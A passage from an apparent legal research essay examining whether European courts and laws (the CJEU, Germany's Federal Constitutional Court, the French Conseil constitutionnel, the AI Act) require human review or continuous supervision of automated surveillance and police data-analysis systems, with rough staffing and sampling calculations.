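The French government argued that any review the Court required should be fully automated. It pointed to the volume of requests and claimed that the review would be purely objective, since it would only verify that each report contained the required information, without evaluating anything. The Court did not accept this description of the task. If it had, it would have been hard to say what a person could add.

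The CJEU held that, in a criminal investigation, the reviewing body must strike a fair balance between the needs of the investigation and the privacy of the people concerned. This balancing requires the involvement of a natural person, especially because large-scale automatic processing puts privacy at risk. Prior review can therefore "in no case" be entirely automated. The Court added that a fully automated review cannot, in principle, ensure that access stays within what is strictly necessary or protect people effectively against abuse. Software may verify some of the information in the reports, as long as people carry out checks alongside it.

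The Court's conclusion depends entirely on the claim that only a person can balance competing interests, and the Court gave no argument for that claim. It may have thought this obvious. It may also have relied on its earlier case law, which requires a reviewer that is independent, impartial and a third party to the authority requesting the data, and in which the Court has always assumed that such a body consists of people.

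The Court has also settled in advance much of the balance that the reviewer must strike. If the evidence points only to a failure to secure the connection, the reviewer must refuse any access that would allow precise conclusions about the subscriber's private life. If the evidence supports a suspicion of counterfeiting, which a state may treat as serious crime, the reviewer should allow that access. The reviewer still has to judge how much the titles reveal about the subscriber and how good the evidence is. The Court did not examine whether software could make those judgements.

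This ruling does not conflict with the German curfew decision, which concerned a rule that treated everyone in a district alike. At the third stage of the French procedure, the state singles out one subscriber based on what it has learned about them, and the CJEU did not allow it to do so through a general rule and a program alone.

### What the rulings require, and what they leave out

The 2024 ruling requires a human for prior review, which is itself required only for serious interferences. The reviewer decides whether the authority may connect two sets of data, not whether to prosecute, and the prosecutor and the courts become involved later. Human review after access cannot replace prior review, which is meant to stop excessive access before it occurs. The review may follow access only in a duly justified emergency, and must then take place quickly.

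The CJEU wrote that the early, largely automated processing of incoming reports must be accompanied by checks by natural persons, and it did not limit this to the third stage. But the formal ruling, in the official English text (2024), mentions human involvement only for the third stage, where the review "cannot be entirely automated". The broader statement could mean that someone should also sample the reports behind the first two warnings. The Court did not say how many reports to check or how closely, and France's judges have since applied the narrower requirement in the formal ruling.

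The Court's formal ruling also requires, as a separate condition, regular audits of the system by an independent body that is a third party to the authority. The audits must check the system's integrity, its protection against misuse and its reliability in detecting infringements. The Court required them because automated processing will produce some false positives and, above all, because outsiders could obtain a very large amount of personal data. The prior review could not replace these audits, since it covers only the few cases that reach the third stage.

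None of the four rulings requires continuous supervision. The Court requires people to examine individual results and bodies to review the whole system periodically, but nobody has to watch the software while it runs. The Court has not considered and rejected a duty of constant monitoring, so a future case could add one. The French judges had asked about an arrangement fairly close to supervision, in which a machine would do the reviewing and an internal service would oversee it. The Court did not discuss that service separately, but its answer rules out the arrangement unless people independent of the authority actually weigh the interests in each case.

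The Court also does not require human review whenever fundamental rights are at stake. According to COMMUNIA, an association that works on copyright policy, the Court accepted in a case on copyright filters that fully automated filters may block manifestly infringing uploads. Its statement that balancing requires a natural person is therefore best read in the context of that statement, a criminal investigation involving a serious intrusion into private life.

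### Did the Court go beyond the law?

Valentina Lana and Aziz Huq read the 2024 ruling more broadly in *Spillovers and Unexpected Interactions* (2025), also on Verfassungsblog. They argue that it creates a right against machine decisions "far beyond the scope" of existing European law. They suggest that the French copyright code might fall under the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that national law authorises. If so, the Court has extended the right to a human decision considerably further than the legislature did. They leave open whether that is desirable, though one of them has argued elsewhere that the GDPR right lacks solid normative foundations.

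The CJEU held in the same judgment that the GDPR does not apply to Hadopi's processing, so the comparison needs a correction. Because Hadopi helps to prevent and detect criminal offences, its processing falls under a separate directive on data protection in law enforcement. The objection still holds, because that directive also lets national law authorise solely automated decisions if there are appropriate safeguards.

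The argument from the exceptions in the GDPR and the law enforcement directive is weaker than it first appears. Those provisions concern decisions that affect a person, while the Court was ruling on the independent check required before the state gains access to data. The Court derived that check from the Charter, which ranks above both pieces of legislation, so their exceptions can't excuse a state from proportionality. Lana and Huq describe the result as a right against a fully automated decision by the French government, which is too broad because the first two warnings can still go out without anyone having assessed the case.

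The Court did make new law, and one feature of it is odd. The judgment calls for stronger safeguards for more serious interferences, but once prior review is necessary, human review is required regardless of how accurate an automated system is or how many cases there are. The Court could have found automated review inadequate for this system on this evidence. Instead, it adopted a rule for every case of this kind, justified by a premise about balancing that it did not argue for.

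### What happened in France

The Conseil d'État applied the ruling on 30 April 2026, two years after the CJEU delivered it, and found the decree unlawful for two reasons. First, no French law requires internet providers to store identity data and IP addresses separately from each other and from other data in the way the CJEU demands, although the culture minister maintained that the four largest providers do so in practice. Second, the decree allowed Arcom to link a subscriber to pirated works a third time without approval from a court or an independent body. The judges repeated that this approval cannot be fully automated.

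They ordered the government to bring the decree into line. Until it does, Arcom may link subscribers to works only in order to send the first two warnings, according to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* (2026). For minor offences, Arcom may ask a provider for a name only if the provider has stored the data separately.

Two years after the CJEU's ruling, France had not arranged for anyone to review the later cases, so requiring a person has in practice halted the third stage altogether. The warnings that nobody has to review can continue. For now, La Quadrature du Net describes the procedure as "stalled" and Arcom as "a giant spam machine". The government could still create an independent review body, as the group expects it might.

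## What have national courts required of automated systems?

French judges applied a requirement set by the CJEU. Courts elsewhere in Europe developed their own requirements, several of them well before 2024, and few began by asking whether a person was involved. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went into the most detail in its February 2023 ruling on software that searches police records. It treated automation as making an interference more serious and therefore harder to justify.

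### Police records in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir. Hesse's police run it under the name hessenDATA. It lets officers search several databases at once instead of one by one, including investigation files, the log of everyday police cases, phone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. Officers can also use it to look for connections between people, places and objects.

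According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, they used it as a precaution against serious crimes, which the law allowed without any sign of a particular danger. The log also covers witnesses, people who report crimes and people in traffic accidents, so many people in the data had done nothing wrong. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the log was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since having an entry made a person involved.

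Hamburg passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's in 2019 but had not yet used it. Eleven people challenged the two laws. The judges considered only the power to analyse data as a precaution and found it unconstitutional in both states. They declared Hamburg's provision void. They let Hesse keep using its provision until the end of September 2023, but only if officers already suspected a particularly serious offence, expected similar offences that would endanger life or the security of the state, and explained in writing each time why the data would help.

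### Why the analysis is an interference of its own

German constitutional law has long required a new justification when the state uses data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. This principle, purpose limitation, protects the right to informational self-determination, which is roughly a person's right to control what others do with their data. It still allows much of the combining of information from different cases that detectives have always done. The police already held this data lawfully, so it is unclear whether searching it needs further justification.

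The court held that purpose limitation may not be enough when software combines the data. Software can process far more data than officers could and fill gaps in what the police know about someone by using correlations and assumptions about that person's contacts. The result can come close to a full profile. The analysis is therefore a separate interference that needs its own justification. It affects everyone whose data the software processes, including people it never flags.

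The judges supported this by arguing that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of data, so what the police could find out depended on how much work they could get through. The software is meant to remove that limit. The judges accepted this as a legitimate aim but said it exposes people to new risks.

On this account, officers used to protect people's privacy partly by working slowly. The CJEU gives its reviewers a different role, which is to catch errors and weigh interests. An official who checks the results cannot restore the old protection, because the software has already drawn the connections.

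### How data and method set the severity

Both laws easily passed the first three steps of the proportionality test. Preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, the software helps, and the judges held that no milder means would produce the same leads equally effectively. The obvious milder means is for officers to search by hand, but the Hesse government had argued that they would miss leads, especially under time pressure. The necessity step therefore does little to protect human decision-making where the machine's advantage is the volume it can handle. However, the judges dealt with necessity very briefly and did not consider letting officers use the software but requiring them to review every connection before relying on it.

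The remaining step was balancing. A more serious interference needs more justification, and the court said its seriousness depends mainly on which data the police may use and which methods they may apply to it.

Parliament can make the restriction of rights less severe by limiting the data. It can exclude social media, biometric or intelligence service data, and it can limit the analysis to suspects and their close contacts. It can also require officers to add files by hand for each analysis, or give access to only a few trained staff. These last two measures involve people, but their purpose is to limit the amount of data.

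The methods range from simple matching, where an officer enters a name and the software looks for it elsewhere, to open-ended searches. The interference becomes more serious as the search depends less on the facts of a case. It is especially serious if the software looks for statistical anomalies and the police form a suspicion only because of what it finds. The judges held that the police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits the methods. Error rates, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of retracing the software's connections also affect how serious the interference is.

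The judgment also mentions a cap on how many matching steps the software may run before somebody has to prompt it again. This is the closest the court comes to giving weight to human involvement during the analysis, but the cap reduces the severity of the interference because it limits how much data the police can link.

### Machine ratings and self-learning systems

Some software assesses people as well as reporting matches, for example by rating how dangerous someone is. The court called the use of such software a particularly serious interference with rights. It did not say that only an officer may judge how dangerous a person is.

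The judges were also wary of self-learning systems, which can refine the profiles police officers use or create new ones. Over time, such a system can move so far from its original programming that its results are hard to check. The judges cited the CJEU's passenger ruling on this point and warned that state oversight of the technology could become impossible. They added that rigidly programmed software can also be too complex for its users to follow, so banning self-learning systems would not solve the problem of opacity.

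The CJEU read the passenger directive as excluding self-learning systems, but the German court allows the police to use them if special procedural safeguards make up for the loss of scrutiny. The German court requires a law to expressly rule them out only if that law lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger.

The judges did not specify what these safeguards should be, which is the question that matters most here. They declined to decide whether the existing procedures were adequate for self-learning systems because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail. It is therefore unclear whether they would have required human review of each result.

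Hamburg's parliament had tried to exclude self-learning software by calling the process "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the judges found that the new wording did not exclude it. They also rejected the arguments that the technology was not yet that powerful and that the police did not plan to use it that broadly. They assess a law by what it permits, so a law that permits machines to rate people needs a justification for such ratings even if no police force has bought the software.

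### A higher threshold instead of a ban

The court did not prohibit any of these methods outright. It held that the conditions the law must set before the police may use them depend on the level of severity.

| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example detailed profiles of individuals | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
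| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a purpose of particular weight without such a danger |
| No more revealing than what police could realistically find by hand, or aimed only at dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time, and that particular people, whose identity the police know at least roughly, will be involved. General experience of crime is not enough.

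The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set almost no limits on data or methods. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, describes them as creating a power to profile people and groups with "just one click". The laws therefore needed the strictest threshold, but they required only a "justified" individual case, which fell far short of it.

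Hesse's police did involve people before each analysis. The ministry said that officers always checked whether the legal conditions were met, and acted only where they suspected that someone had already committed a crime and would probably commit more. The court accepted that assessing each case rules out purely speculative searches. But the police had also listed types of crime for which they always assumed that further crimes would follow, and they routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable. Officers applying so loose a standard do not limit the power very much. Hesse also had not written any of this practice into the law.

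The higher threshold gives people a larger role. Somebody has to establish the facts that point to a danger before the software runs, and for precautionary analyses the court also calls for written reasons in each case. The CJEU requires human review after a match and before any measure, whereas under the German approach the important judgement comes before the search. The Federal Constitutional Court also requires oversight by data protection officers, who may use random checks, and it suggests that the state may have to monitor how complex software performs over time.

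The judgment does not support the claim that a person must decide, but it does not settle the question, because officers in Hesse still decided what to do with the results and the judges never considered a measure that takes effect without anyone's involvement. A weakness of their approach is that a strict threshold reduces how often the police use the software but does not make it more accurate, so it does not protect a witness whom the police wrongly suspect during a real emergency.

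### The federal bills of 2026

German law still gives investigators no express power to use such platforms to solve crimes, as distinct from preventing them. The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a bill to amend the Code of Criminal Procedure, would let investigators analyse merged police data if specific facts lead them to suspect a serious crime. They could use the analysis to solve that crime or to find a person wanted in criminal proceedings.

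Under this bill, an officer would have to start each analysis by hand, for a specific reason, with search terms that come from the facts of a case. The software could only prepare data so that the authorities can make their own assessments and decisions. The bill would also prohibit decisions that rest solely on the automated analysis if they have adverse legal consequences for a person or significantly impair that person. It does not specify who must order an analysis, although it would require a prosecutor's order, except in urgent cases, for a separate power to match faces against the internet.

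A second bill covers the federal police forces, including the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) contains the same ban on solely automated decisions. Under its main rule for the BKA, the office's president, a deputy or an official qualified to serve as a judge would have to order each analysis, and specially trained staff would have to carry it out. The rule does not require officers to start the analysis by hand or use search terms, and it does not limit the software to preparing data. The bill would also let the BKA train self-learning systems on personal data it already holds.

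Neither data-analysis clause rules out self-learning systems. For crimes that have not happened yet, the BKA clause uses a threshold that closely follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger. The government has thus accepted the strict threshold but kept its freedom over methods. In its 2023 judgment, the court expressly left open whether a law with a strict threshold must still limit data and methods.

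Several lawyers think the government and the states have done too little. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the ways the court identified to reduce the severity of the interference, above all the choice of databases. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that, before any analysis, the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. He considers the powers unconstitutional because they set no time limits or minimum conditions for storing the data. A human check on the results of the analysis would not answer his objection.

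Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the bills leave important questions about human control, discrimination and legal protection unanswered. The government can point to the ban on solely automated decisions and, for criminal investigations, to the requirement that searches be started manually. But neither clause specifies what an officer must verify before acting on a connection the software has found. It is also unclear whether a decision to look more closely at someone counts as a significant impairment. If it does not, the ban would not cover the step at which innocent people are most likely to come under suspicion. Rohrbach's criticism seems right on human control, even though the bills do require some human involvement.

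EU law may fill part of the gap. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says police analysis tools already regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act, which would subject them to its rules on human oversight. She regards the constitutional limits as largely unsettled.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, debated the bills on 8 July 2026 and sent them to committee, according to its *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The Greens called the bills unbalanced and too vague, and reported in their motion that the federal data protection commissioner also found them incompatible with higher-ranking law. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, raised no objections to the police bill. In October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) described the powers as still planned.

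### New police laws and the lawsuits against them

Other powers are already in force under a new Federal Police Act, which took effect on 28 October 2026. *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026), in the German civil liberties and policing journal CILIP, reports that the governing coalition made a last-minute addition of two kinds of video analysis, real-time facial recognition and software that recognises patterns of movement. Examples of such movements in *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, a report by the news agency dpa, include someone swinging a fist or drawing a knife, and a helpless person falling onto railway tracks.

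The states are moving in the same direction. In 2025 Baden-Württemberg drafted the *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), which would let its police join unconnected databases, as Hesse had done. Berlin authorised video analysis of behaviour in late 2025, and Saxony's new police law took effect in August 2026. *KI für alle* (Jennissen, 2026), a critical survey of these laws, lists similar plans in Lower Saxony, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia.

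Jennissen also describes a trial of behaviour-recognition cameras in Mannheim and Hamburg. When the software raises an alarm, a person reviews the scene before the police send a patrol. Of more than 1,400 alarms, the police considered eleven relevant, and only one led to criminal proceedings. The human check presumably spared many people a visit from the police, but the software still analysed the movements of everyone who walked past.

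Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that the system intrudes on people little more than ordinary video surveillance does. He called it at most a useful assistant and thought it needed no special law. His conclusions are hard to reconcile with the Federal Constitutional Court's view that automated analysis can be a separate interference with rights even when officers decide what happens next. Jennissen makes a similar objection, based on the court's earlier ruling on number-plate scanning.

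These disputes are now reaching the courts. Hesse's police have used live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station since July 2025, and the only hit Jennissen knows of helped them find a missing teenager. Doña Carmen, a local association, has sued in the administrative court and wants it to refer the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, has filed constitutional complaints against the data-analysis powers of North Rhine-Westphalia (2022) and Bavaria (2025). These complaints could let the Constitutional Court specify the safeguards it left open in 2023.

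### Where the human role entered in other countries

In Britain the main issue was legality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Officers looked at each match before approaching anyone. The court found the scheme unlawful because it gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court rejected the claim that the scheme was disproportionate because it agreed with the lower court that the effect on Bridges, the claimant, was negligible compared with the benefits.

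The court considered the human check under a different rule, the duty of public bodies to consider equality. The police argued that an officer would catch the software's mistakes. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that a check by an officer did not release the force from its duty to find out whether the software was biased.

A later challenge to London's Metropolitan Police also focused on how much freedom officers had in using facial recognition. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, after a false match.

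SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Officials investigated before anyone lost a benefit, but the Hague District Court held in February 2020 that a risk report still had a significant effect on a person's private life. It left open whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough for the court to find a fair balance, and the officials' involvement did not make up for that.

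In 2021, Slovakia's Constitutional Court considered the tax authority's automated risk scoring of businesses. It warned against an impersonal state in which nobody can explain decisions or is responsible for them. It treated the problem as part of proportionality, which requires the law itself to provide enough safeguards, including transparency, ways for individuals to protect themselves, and supervision of the system before and after the authority starts using it. These safeguards are closer to system audits and later human review than to a requirement that an official assess each business.

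Only Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, set a general requirement of human involvement. In December 2019 it ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools across the country. It held that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision, and that a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The Council based this on the GDPR's rule against solely automated decisions, not on proportionality. It is not clear why the requirement should apply generally, since the GDPR lets national law make exceptions to that rule.

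The Council also saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, which conflicts with the German rule on automated administrative acts. The teachers won mainly because nobody could explain how the algorithm had allocated the posts, so the Council did not have to decide whether a fully explained allocation would have been unlawful simply because no official had checked it.

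## Must a person watch the system all the time?

None of the courts discussed so far has required anyone to watch a system continuously. French law comes closest. In April 2023 the French parliament adopted a law that let the authorities run software on live camera footage at the 2024 Olympic Games and other large events, provided the software stays "permanently" under its operators' control. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, upheld the scheme the following month. If a restriction needs continuous supervision to be proportionate, the reason would probably appear in this ruling.

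### The Olympic cameras

The software searches images from street cameras, public transport and drones for events that the government has listed by decree. Examples in Public Sénat's *JO 2030 : La loi olympique définitivement adoptée par le Parlement* include an abandoned bag, a car driving the wrong way and someone carrying a weapon. When the software detects one, it alerts the police, the fire service or transport security staff.

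More than sixty members of parliament challenged the law, arguing among other things that letting algorithms process people's images without any human involvement violated human dignity. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) rejects that objection without discussing it separately, and considers the human role only under the right to privacy. There the Conseil reasoned, much as the German Federal Constitutional Court had three months earlier, that the software does not change how the cameras collect images but greatly increases how much the police can learn from them. The law must therefore contain "particular safeguards".

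The law contained several safeguards. It limited the software to events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, so a risk to property was not enough. A prefect, the state's representative in each département, had to authorise each use in a reasoned decision that people could challenge in court. An authorisation lasted a month at most, though the prefect could renew it, and the experiment ended on 31 March 2025. The software could not use facial recognition or other biometric data, or link its results to other databases. It could only raise alerts, and no decision about an individual could rest on its output alone. The last safeguard the Conseil considered was permanent human control.

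The Conseil then found that the scheme respected privacy in light of all these safeguards together. It did not rank them or say that any particular one was essential. The only wording it found too weak was the statute's provision that a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it have gone. The Conseil held that the prefect must end it immediately. This does not prove that time limits mattered more than human control, because a court has no reason to correct a rule that parliament drafted well.

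The Conseil's rulings on police drones are better evidence. In 2021 it struck down a law on drones because of its broad purposes and its lack of limits on time and area, among other defects. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), its official commentary on the Olympic ruling, notes that none of these features was unconstitutional by itself, but that together they were. In 2022 the Conseil accepted a tighter law for the national police and rejected a version for municipal police, partly because the prefect could not end an authorisation at any time. Officers would have flown the drones and viewed the pictures in both rejected schemes, so continuous human control is evidently not enough to make surveillance proportionate. The Olympic ruling cannot show whether such control is necessary, since the Conseil never had to consider a scheme without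 it.

### What "permanent control" can mean

Parliament can hardly have meant that somebody must watch everything the software analyses, because the government had justified the software by arguing that nobody could watch all the cameras. Its impact study, which the commentary quotes, called live viewing of all the images "materially impossible". In 2020 the Paris police could draw on 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 that belonged to others. Even on the generous assumption that one operator could follow 16 screens, watching them all would take about 2,600 people at any moment.

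The Conseil's wording supports a looser reading. It found that the software's development, use and any later changes remain permanently under human control, and people cannot supervise a program's development from a control room. This most plausibly means that particular people are responsible for the system, receive its alerts and can switch it off. Someone might still have to be on duty whenever the software runs, but the Conseil did not specify how attentive that person must be.

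Members of parliament noticed part of this difficulty. The Senate had added a requirement that the software include measures of human control. In committee at the Assemblée nationale, the rapporteur, Guillaume Vuilletet, replied that software does not itself contain human control, and proposed placing the duty on the supplier. Lenormand, Acquaviva and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter rule in *Amendement n° CL14*, which would have guaranteed a human decision at every stage of the processing. They withdrew it before it was debated. According to its explanatory note, it was the first parliamentary amendment written by an AI.

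### When the algorithm may decide alone

Five years earlier, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) had upheld a law that allows French authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. The senators who brought the case objected that officials would give up their power to assess people's situations, and that some algorithms can revise their own rules. The Conseil answered that the authority still assesses the individual, using an algorithm that applies criteria the authority set in advance.

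The Conseil constitutionnel attached weight to several conditions, which its commentary sets out. An automated decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features to the person affected on request. If the authority cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person can go to court or appeal to the administration, which must then reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

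The authority must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain in detail how the algorithm treated a particular person. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and approves the revisions. Staff can do this before a new version goes into use. The word for control, *maîtrise*, appears again in the Olympic ruling. In 2018 it did not mean that a person had to watch the system continuously, because the same law let the algorithm decide alone.

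In decision 2019-796 DC, the Conseil considered a three-year experiment in which the tax and customs authorities automatically collected and analysed publicly accessible content on online platforms to look for fraud. It upheld most of the scheme, relying on a ban on facial recognition, a rule that only specially authorised officials of at least a certain rank could run the software, and people's rights to see and correct their data. None of these safeguards required anybody to monitor the software while it ran. The Conseil struck down one use, searching for people who had ignored a formal demand to file a tax return, because the authority already knew about that offence and did not need the software to find it. This reasoning is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test, and more supervision would not have fixed the problem.

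The three rulings concern different interferences, so they don't establish a general rule. The algorithm in the 2018 case makes decisions about people who know about them and can contest them, while someone who walks past an Olympic camera usually cannot tell whether the software misread them. Secrecy and scale may justify more supervision of police software. Even so, the Conseil allowed the state to issue binding decisions without a supervisor, which it could not have done if proportionality always required one.

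### More cameras, the same supervision

The camera experiment ended on schedule in March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it, but the Conseil struck down the extension that April because it was unrelated to the bill that contained it. A committee had evaluated the experiment and, according to the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and also judges cases, found that the software was useful for some events but not others and did not infringe any civil liberty.

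In February 2026 parliament adopted a law for the 2030 Winter Games that reopened the experiment until the end of 2027. A few months later, RIPOST, a broader law on everyday security, extended it to the end of 2030. The software may now also cover buildings and public places that are at particular risk, even permanently, and the interior minister decides which ones. The transport minister has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports (Başhoruz, 2026, *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*). The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, and La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* does not list algorithmic video among the provisions struck down.

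An authorisation can now last three months, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. The limits on time and place have loosened, while the rule on human control, which places little burden on the state, has stayed. If the safeguards of 2023 were sufficient only together, the remaining ones must now provide more protection. An operator cannot replace a time limit, because the limit reduced how many people the software analysed, while the operator sees only the scenes that trigger an alert.

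Operators also cannot be relied on to notice what the software misses. In the Senate debate, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie said that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and was unreliable for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it only an aid for operators who face a mass of screens and need an alert when something abnormal happens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. If he is right, when the software misses a weapon, the operator gets no alert and has no more reason to look at that screen than before.

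### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor how it works, notice anomalies and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Another provision requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

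Most of this describes what a person must be able to do and does not require anyone to watch without interruption. For a low-volume system, an organisation could probably comply by having a trained official review its logs and respond to its alarms. For a system that acts quickly on many people, the same article may well require someone on duty. The Act therefore makes continuous supervision depend on risk, whereas the French statute requires permanent control of every authorised use.

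Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's recitals allow one of them to be the operator. Because this requirement applies to each match, it can be met even if nobody monitors the system between matches.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large, and it covers the fields in which a false match can do the most damage. "Disproportionate" here refers to the burden on the authority, so a legislature could use the language of proportionality to remove a human check that protects the people whose rights are restricted.

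These duties do not yet apply to most systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification and many policing tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, the French cameras may fall outside Article 14, because software that spots an abandoned bag without identifying anybody is not clearly on the high-risk list.

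### Watching a system and assessing a case

A supervisor watches how a system behaves, checking for example whether the number of alerts has jumped, a camera has failed, or one district has suddenly started to produce most of the matches. An official who assesses a case asks whether the restriction is justified for that particular person, and may need to know things about them that the system never recorded. Much of the appeal of continuous supervision comes from imagining that the supervisor also assesses individual cases.

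Suppose a system produces 5,000 results an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so someone who looked at every result would have 0.72 seconds for each. If a proper assessment takes two minutes, one person can do 30 an hour, and the agency needs 167 people on duty at once. A service that runs day and night needs almost five people working 35-hour weeks to fill each post, so that comes to about 800 staff. In general, the number of people on duty must be at least

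N × t / 3,600

where N is the number of results per hour and t is the number of seconds that each assessment takes. Requiring two people to verify each result doubles it.

The number falls quickly if the software restricts only a few of the people it processes. If one result in a thousand leads to a restriction, the official receives five cases an hour and can spend 12 minutes on each. The French cameras and the EU's passenger screening work roughly this way, with officials seeing only what the software flags. But the official could then assess these cases from a queue without watching the system. No official assesses the other 4,995 people, although the CJEU and the German court both regard the automated analysis itself as an interference with their rights.

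So a rule that someone must always watch the system does not guarantee that any person's case is assessed individually. If there are few enough restrictions for one person to assess each of them, that assessment protects people. If there are too many, the supervisor can protect people only by noticing that the whole system has gone wrong.

### Sampling, alarms and the power to stop

A permanent supervisor can quickly notice that a system has gone wrong, which limits the number of people affected. Suppose that the system above runs day and night, that every result restricts someone, and that a fault makes 1 percent of the results wrong. The system then wrongly restricts 50 people an hour. If a supervisor notices within an hour and stops the system, the fault affects about 50 people. If the fault starts at six in the evening and staff discover it at eight the next morning, it affects 700.

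Agencies can also find faults by sampling. The system produces 120,000 results a day, of which 1,200 are wrong. If officials properly examine 300 random results each day, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That should reveal the problem within a day or two if the officials recognise the errors, though studies of human reviewers give some reason to doubt that they will. But each day's sample will include only about three of the 1,200 people affected.

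Automatic alarms are faster and work around the clock. Software can, for example, pause a system if the share of people it flags doubles within an hour. But such an alarm detects only changes, so it will miss a fault that was there from the beginning. The voice-recognition software that the UK Home Office used against foreign students may have had such a fault. If so, the alarm would not have gone off, while checking a careful sample of cases might have exposed the errors early.

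| Method | What it is good at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent supervisor | Stopping a visible fault quickly | Errors in single cases, and faults that look normal on a screen |
| Random sampling | Finding steady errors, including old ones | Most of the individuals affected, and anything that happens between samples |
| Automatic alarm | Reacting to sudden change at any hour | Faults present from the start, and faults nobody thought to measure |
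| Official on call who can stop the system | Acting on an alarm or a complaint | Anything that nobody reports |

Together, sampling, alarms and an on-call official cover most of what a permanent supervisor does and some things a supervisor cannot. They differ from the system audits the CJEU required in 2024 mainly in frequency, since staff would sample every day and the alarms would run constantly.

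The best argument for a permanent supervisor is that people notice things nobody thought to measure. Someone might see that the software keeps mistaking wheelchair users for people who have fallen over, which no alarm would catch. People do notice such errors, but usually by examining individual cases. An official who reads 300 cases a day is more likely to spot the pattern than one who watches 5,000 an hour go by.

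A named official who is on call and has a duty to respond is as answerable as one watching a screen. Constant supervision is therefore not needed to meet another demand its defenders could make, that somebody be answerable at every moment, whether or not they ever intervene.

Under the necessity step, a supervised system counts as a milder alternative only if supervision would prevent some wrongful restrictions. If the state already checks samples of decisions, has alarms and can stop the system, constant supervision helps only between the start of a fault and the moment someone stops the system. Whether proportionality requires a supervisor then depends on what harm the system can do to people in that time. An agency can withdraw a mistaken warning letter the next day. But software that locked the gates of a metro station whenever it detected a crowd could get people hurt within a minute,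 before an official on call at home could intervene. While the software ran, the state would need someone at the station with the power to open the gates. Otherwise, it would have to leave the locking to staff.

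## Can a rule written in advance settle proportionality?

A gate that can hurt people within a minute needs someone beside it. Most automated restrictions are more routine, such as a fine, a tax bill or a notice that a benefit will stop. For these, there is a simple argument that no person has to make the decision.

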